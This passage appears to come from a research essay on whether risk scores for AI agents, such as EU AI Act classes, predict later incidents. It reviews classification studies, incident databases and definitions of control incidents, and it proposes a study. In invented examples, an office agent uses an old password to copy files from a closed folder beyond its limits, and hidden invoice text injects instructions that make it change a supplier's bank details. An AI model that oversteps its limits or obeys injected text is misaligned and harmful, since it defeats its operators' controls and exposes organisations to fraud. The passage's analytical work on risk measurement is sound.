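Some of the unclear cases depended on details that startups don't publish. Battery analytics software, for example, might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure. Software that plans staff shifts from expected customer numbers might be low-risk, but could be high-risk if it used employees' personal characteristics.

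Even people who know their own system can find the Act hard to apply. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied 78 employees of a large industrial company who used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems. In the main phase, 21 of 67 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside check. In the earlier phase, people with broad or unfinished systems often struggled, which suggests that the office agent would be harder to classify than the screener. Several also answered questions about prohibited practices based on imagined misuse rather than intended use.

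None of these studies reports how well two people agreed when independently classifying the same real systems under the final Act. The closest result is in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), where four people sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three categories, with a kappa of 0.69. They agreed most on duties to keep documents and least on which requirements concerned risks specific to AI.

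### Language models as assessors

A language model could classify thousands of systems cheaply. In the appliedAI Institute's study, five models voted on each use case and two people checked the result. The models' labels matched the final labels for 89.6% of the 559 startups (kappa = 0.84).

The figure probably overstates how well the models did, because the reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own. The reviewers lowered 55 startups from high-risk and raised none to it. This may be because the models were cautious, but automation bias could also have hidden some of their errors. A fairer test would have people classify the systems before seeing any label. The models date from around early 2025, so current ones may do better.

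Easy test cases can also inflate a model's score. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 scenarios to fit four risk levels, then tested a system that looks up the law before answering. The system scored 0.87 for prohibited uses and 0.85 for high-risk uses on the F1 measure, which combines the share of flagged cases that were correct with the share of true cases that the system found. Because the language model wrote each scenario to fit a category, the set probably contains few borderline cases like the battery software.

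Results on real events were much worse. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected news reports of AI incidents and had experts label 2,285 incidents, including by the EU AI Act's risk levels. The experts agreed with a kappa of 0.74, though they too started from a model's suggestions. The best language model tested matched the experts' risk level only 54% of the time. News reports often leave out a system's intended purpose, so the task is harder than classifying a product from its provider's description.

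Models can also hedge when the answer is clear. One question in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) described a system that was plainly not high-risk. GPT-5.5 answered that it "would not normally be high-risk" and added exceptions. The judge considered this answer too ambiguous, and a company deciding whether to register its product would still need a lawyer.

### Whether anyone has tested a score against later incidents

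To test whether a score is valid as well as reliable, researchers would have to score systems and later check whether those with higher scores had more or worse incidents. No published study appears to have done this for agents.

The ARC paper opens with real incidents, including a state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code to spy on roughly 30 targets, but it doesn't use ARC to rate the systems involved.

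Other projects use incidents in ways that can't validate a score. *CORTEX* (2025) bases its risk score partly on them, giving the highest likelihood rating to the kinds of failure that appear most often in the AI Incident Database. Checking the score against the same incidents would be circular, but incidents from later years could be used to test it. *RiskLens* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) matches 2,034 past incidents to 10,443 AI products to suggest what might go wrong with each product. Tang and Zhang evaluated the tool with 21 users but didn't check whether the suggested problems later happened.

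No such test supports the EU's risk classes either. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), they are based on an abstract assessment by the legislator and the Commission. That assessment may well be right about hiring software, but it wasn't derived from measured rates of harm.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether scores predict incidents. It compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had previously disclosed. In about half of the incidents, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk. The matching was generous, since a general warning about a company's AI counted as a match. At Alphabet, only 5 of 27 incidents matched a passage about the same kind of system or use.

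This comparison shows how many incidents the companies failed to warn about, but not how many of their warnings were false alarms, because every product in the sample had an incident. Disclosing every imaginable risk, or rating every agent high-risk, would result in no missed incidents.

### What incident databases record

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names three commonly cited collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and a repository called AIAAIC. Each has its own categories of harm.

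Some entries in the AI Incident Database record how autonomously the technology operated at the time of the incident, a field included in the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. That record is more useful than the autonomy level in the product's documentation, because the user may have turned off the approval steps.

RiskNet is much larger, with 54,386 incidents from about 265,000 news reports. Its records cover the system, the cause, the people affected and the severity of the harm. They have no separate fields for what the system had permission to do, whether a person approved the action or whether anyone could reverse it. Journalists would rarely know a system's permissions anyway. If the office agent paid a forged invoice, a newspaper might report the amount but not that 26 of the agent's 40 permissions were unused.

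Many of the incidents are also irrelevant to a score for a company's own agents. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18% of RiskNet's labels, and fraud and scams make up 12%. Many of these incidents presumably involve people deliberately using AI to harm others, which the finance manager's payment limit is not meant to prevent.

### Which events to count

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have recently offered clearer definitions. In a *control incident*, an agent breaks its operator's limits without being told to. A *near miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

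NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced in November as Internal Report 8621, covers a broader set of events, including cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The two approaches would probably treat the following invented events differently.

| Event | Control incident? | Incident in the broader sense? |
|---|---|---|
| The office agent finds an old password and copies files from a closed folder | Yes | Yes, if this does harm |
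| It tries the same thing, but a security control blocks it | Near miss | Probably not |
| Hidden text in an invoice makes it change a supplier's bank details | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |
| It misreads €430 as €4,300 and pays | Probably not, because the payment is within its limits | Yes |
| The screener ranks a strong applicant 1,900th | No | Yes, if anyone finds out |

The choice of outcome could decide which classification method looks best. If researchers counted only control incidents, the screener would have none, and its classification under the EU AI Act would appear wrong. If they counted wrongly rejected applicants, the number of tools a system has might not predict the outcome at all.

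Near misses have the advantage of being more common than incidents, but people may not identify the same ones. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people used the same rubric to judge which of an agent's 56 actions called for intervention. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Kappa for the three pairs was 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18. Judging when to intervene isn't quite the same as identifying a near miss, but the result suggests that the near misses found in a log could depend mostly on who reviewed it.

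NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organizations set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, but they leave a common severity score to future work. NIST's workshop report also lists collecting evidence and sharing incident information as areas for further work.

### Why a real relationship could stay hidden

Serious incidents are rare. Suppose 1% of low-tier agents and 3% of high-tier agents have one each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study would need about 770 agents in each tier. If near misses were ten times as common in both tiers, a study that counted them instead would need about 60 agents in each.

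Databases also count incidents but not the systems in use, so they don't give incident rates. If companies used 10,000 payment agents and 1,000 screeners, and the agents had twelve incidents and the screeners three, the rates would be 0.12% and 0.3%, and the screeners would have the worse record despite having fewer incidents. The EU's database of high-risk systems could eventually help count the systems in use, but it lists products, and one product may have thousands of users.

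News coverage distorts the counts further. In RiskNet, 30% of incidents appear in only one report each, while the most widely covered incident appears in 151. A commercial collection of negative Chinese news stories supplied about two-thirds of the reports used to identify incidents, so the totals partly reflect which news the researchers could obtain. Companies' own records have a different bias, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

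The hardest problem to correct is that companies put the strongest controls on the agents they rate as most dangerous. Suppose 100 high-tier agents would have ten incidents a year without controls, and 100 low-tier agents would have three. If the company adds approval steps and monitoring that prevent eight of the ten high-tier incidents, the high-tier agents will have two incidents and the low-tier agents three. The score correctly identified the more dangerous group, but anyone who compared the totals would conclude that it had ranked the groups backwards.

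### A study that could test the scores

Researchers could test several scoring methods on the same agents. They might recruit 40 organizations and draw ten agents at random from each one's full inventory, so that the organizations couldn't submit only their safest agents. Before collecting any data, the researchers would publish the list of scores, the definitions of incidents and near misses, and the planned analysis. Otherwise they could try many outcomes and report only the one that favoured a particular score.

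Two trained assessors would then rate each of the 400 agents without seeing each other's answers or a model's suggestions. They would record the EU risk class, the level of autonomy for each main task, the ARC tier, the *Recursive Governance* score and separate ratings for consequence. With 400 systems instead of 100, the confidence interval in the opening example would narrow to about 0.25–0.45.

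A script would collect each agent's permission settings and model version every month. Logs would record tool calls, approvals and attempts that a control blocked. The researchers could then calculate incidents per agent and per 10,000 tool calls, because an agent that makes more calls has more chances to go wrong. If an organization replaced an agent's model during the study, the researchers would analyse the periods before and after the change separately.

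The researchers would follow the agents for a year. After practising on a shared set of examples, two people who didn't know the scores would decide which events were incidents or near misses. To compare how well the organizations notice problems, the researchers could plant the same ten harmless test events in each. An organization that found only five would probably be missing many real events too.

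Data on blocked attempts would help account for unequal controls. If high-tier agents had few incidents but many blocked attempts, the score may have reflected real danger that the controls contained. Researchers could also randomly assign half of the organizations to start using a new control in month three and the rest in month nine. Comparing the two groups between those months would show what the control prevented, without anyone having to remove an existing safeguard from a dangerous agent.

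To compare the scores, researchers could pair each agent that had an incident with each agent that didn't, and count how often the one with the incident had the higher score. A useless score would rank that agent higher in about half the pairs. The researchers should also test a very simple measure, such as whether the agent can spend money or send messages outside the company. If ARC's twelve ratings predicted incidents no better than that one question, companies could skip the ratings.

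The logs would contain almost no information about the screener's mistakes, so systems like it would need a different outcome measure. Each month, a second recruiter could read 50 randomly chosen applications from the 1,800 that nobody opened, mixed with 50 from the top 200, without seeing the ranking. If the recruiter wanted to interview five of the 50 applicants from the unopened group, that would suggest the screener had missed about 180 candidates that month.

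Four hundred agents would still be too few to study the worst accidents. If 2% had a serious incident during the year, there would be only eight to analyse, so several such studies would need to use the same definitions and pool their results. The organizations that volunteered would probably also be more careful than average. A regulator with inspection powers, such as the OCC, could draw a more representative sample from the banks it supervises.
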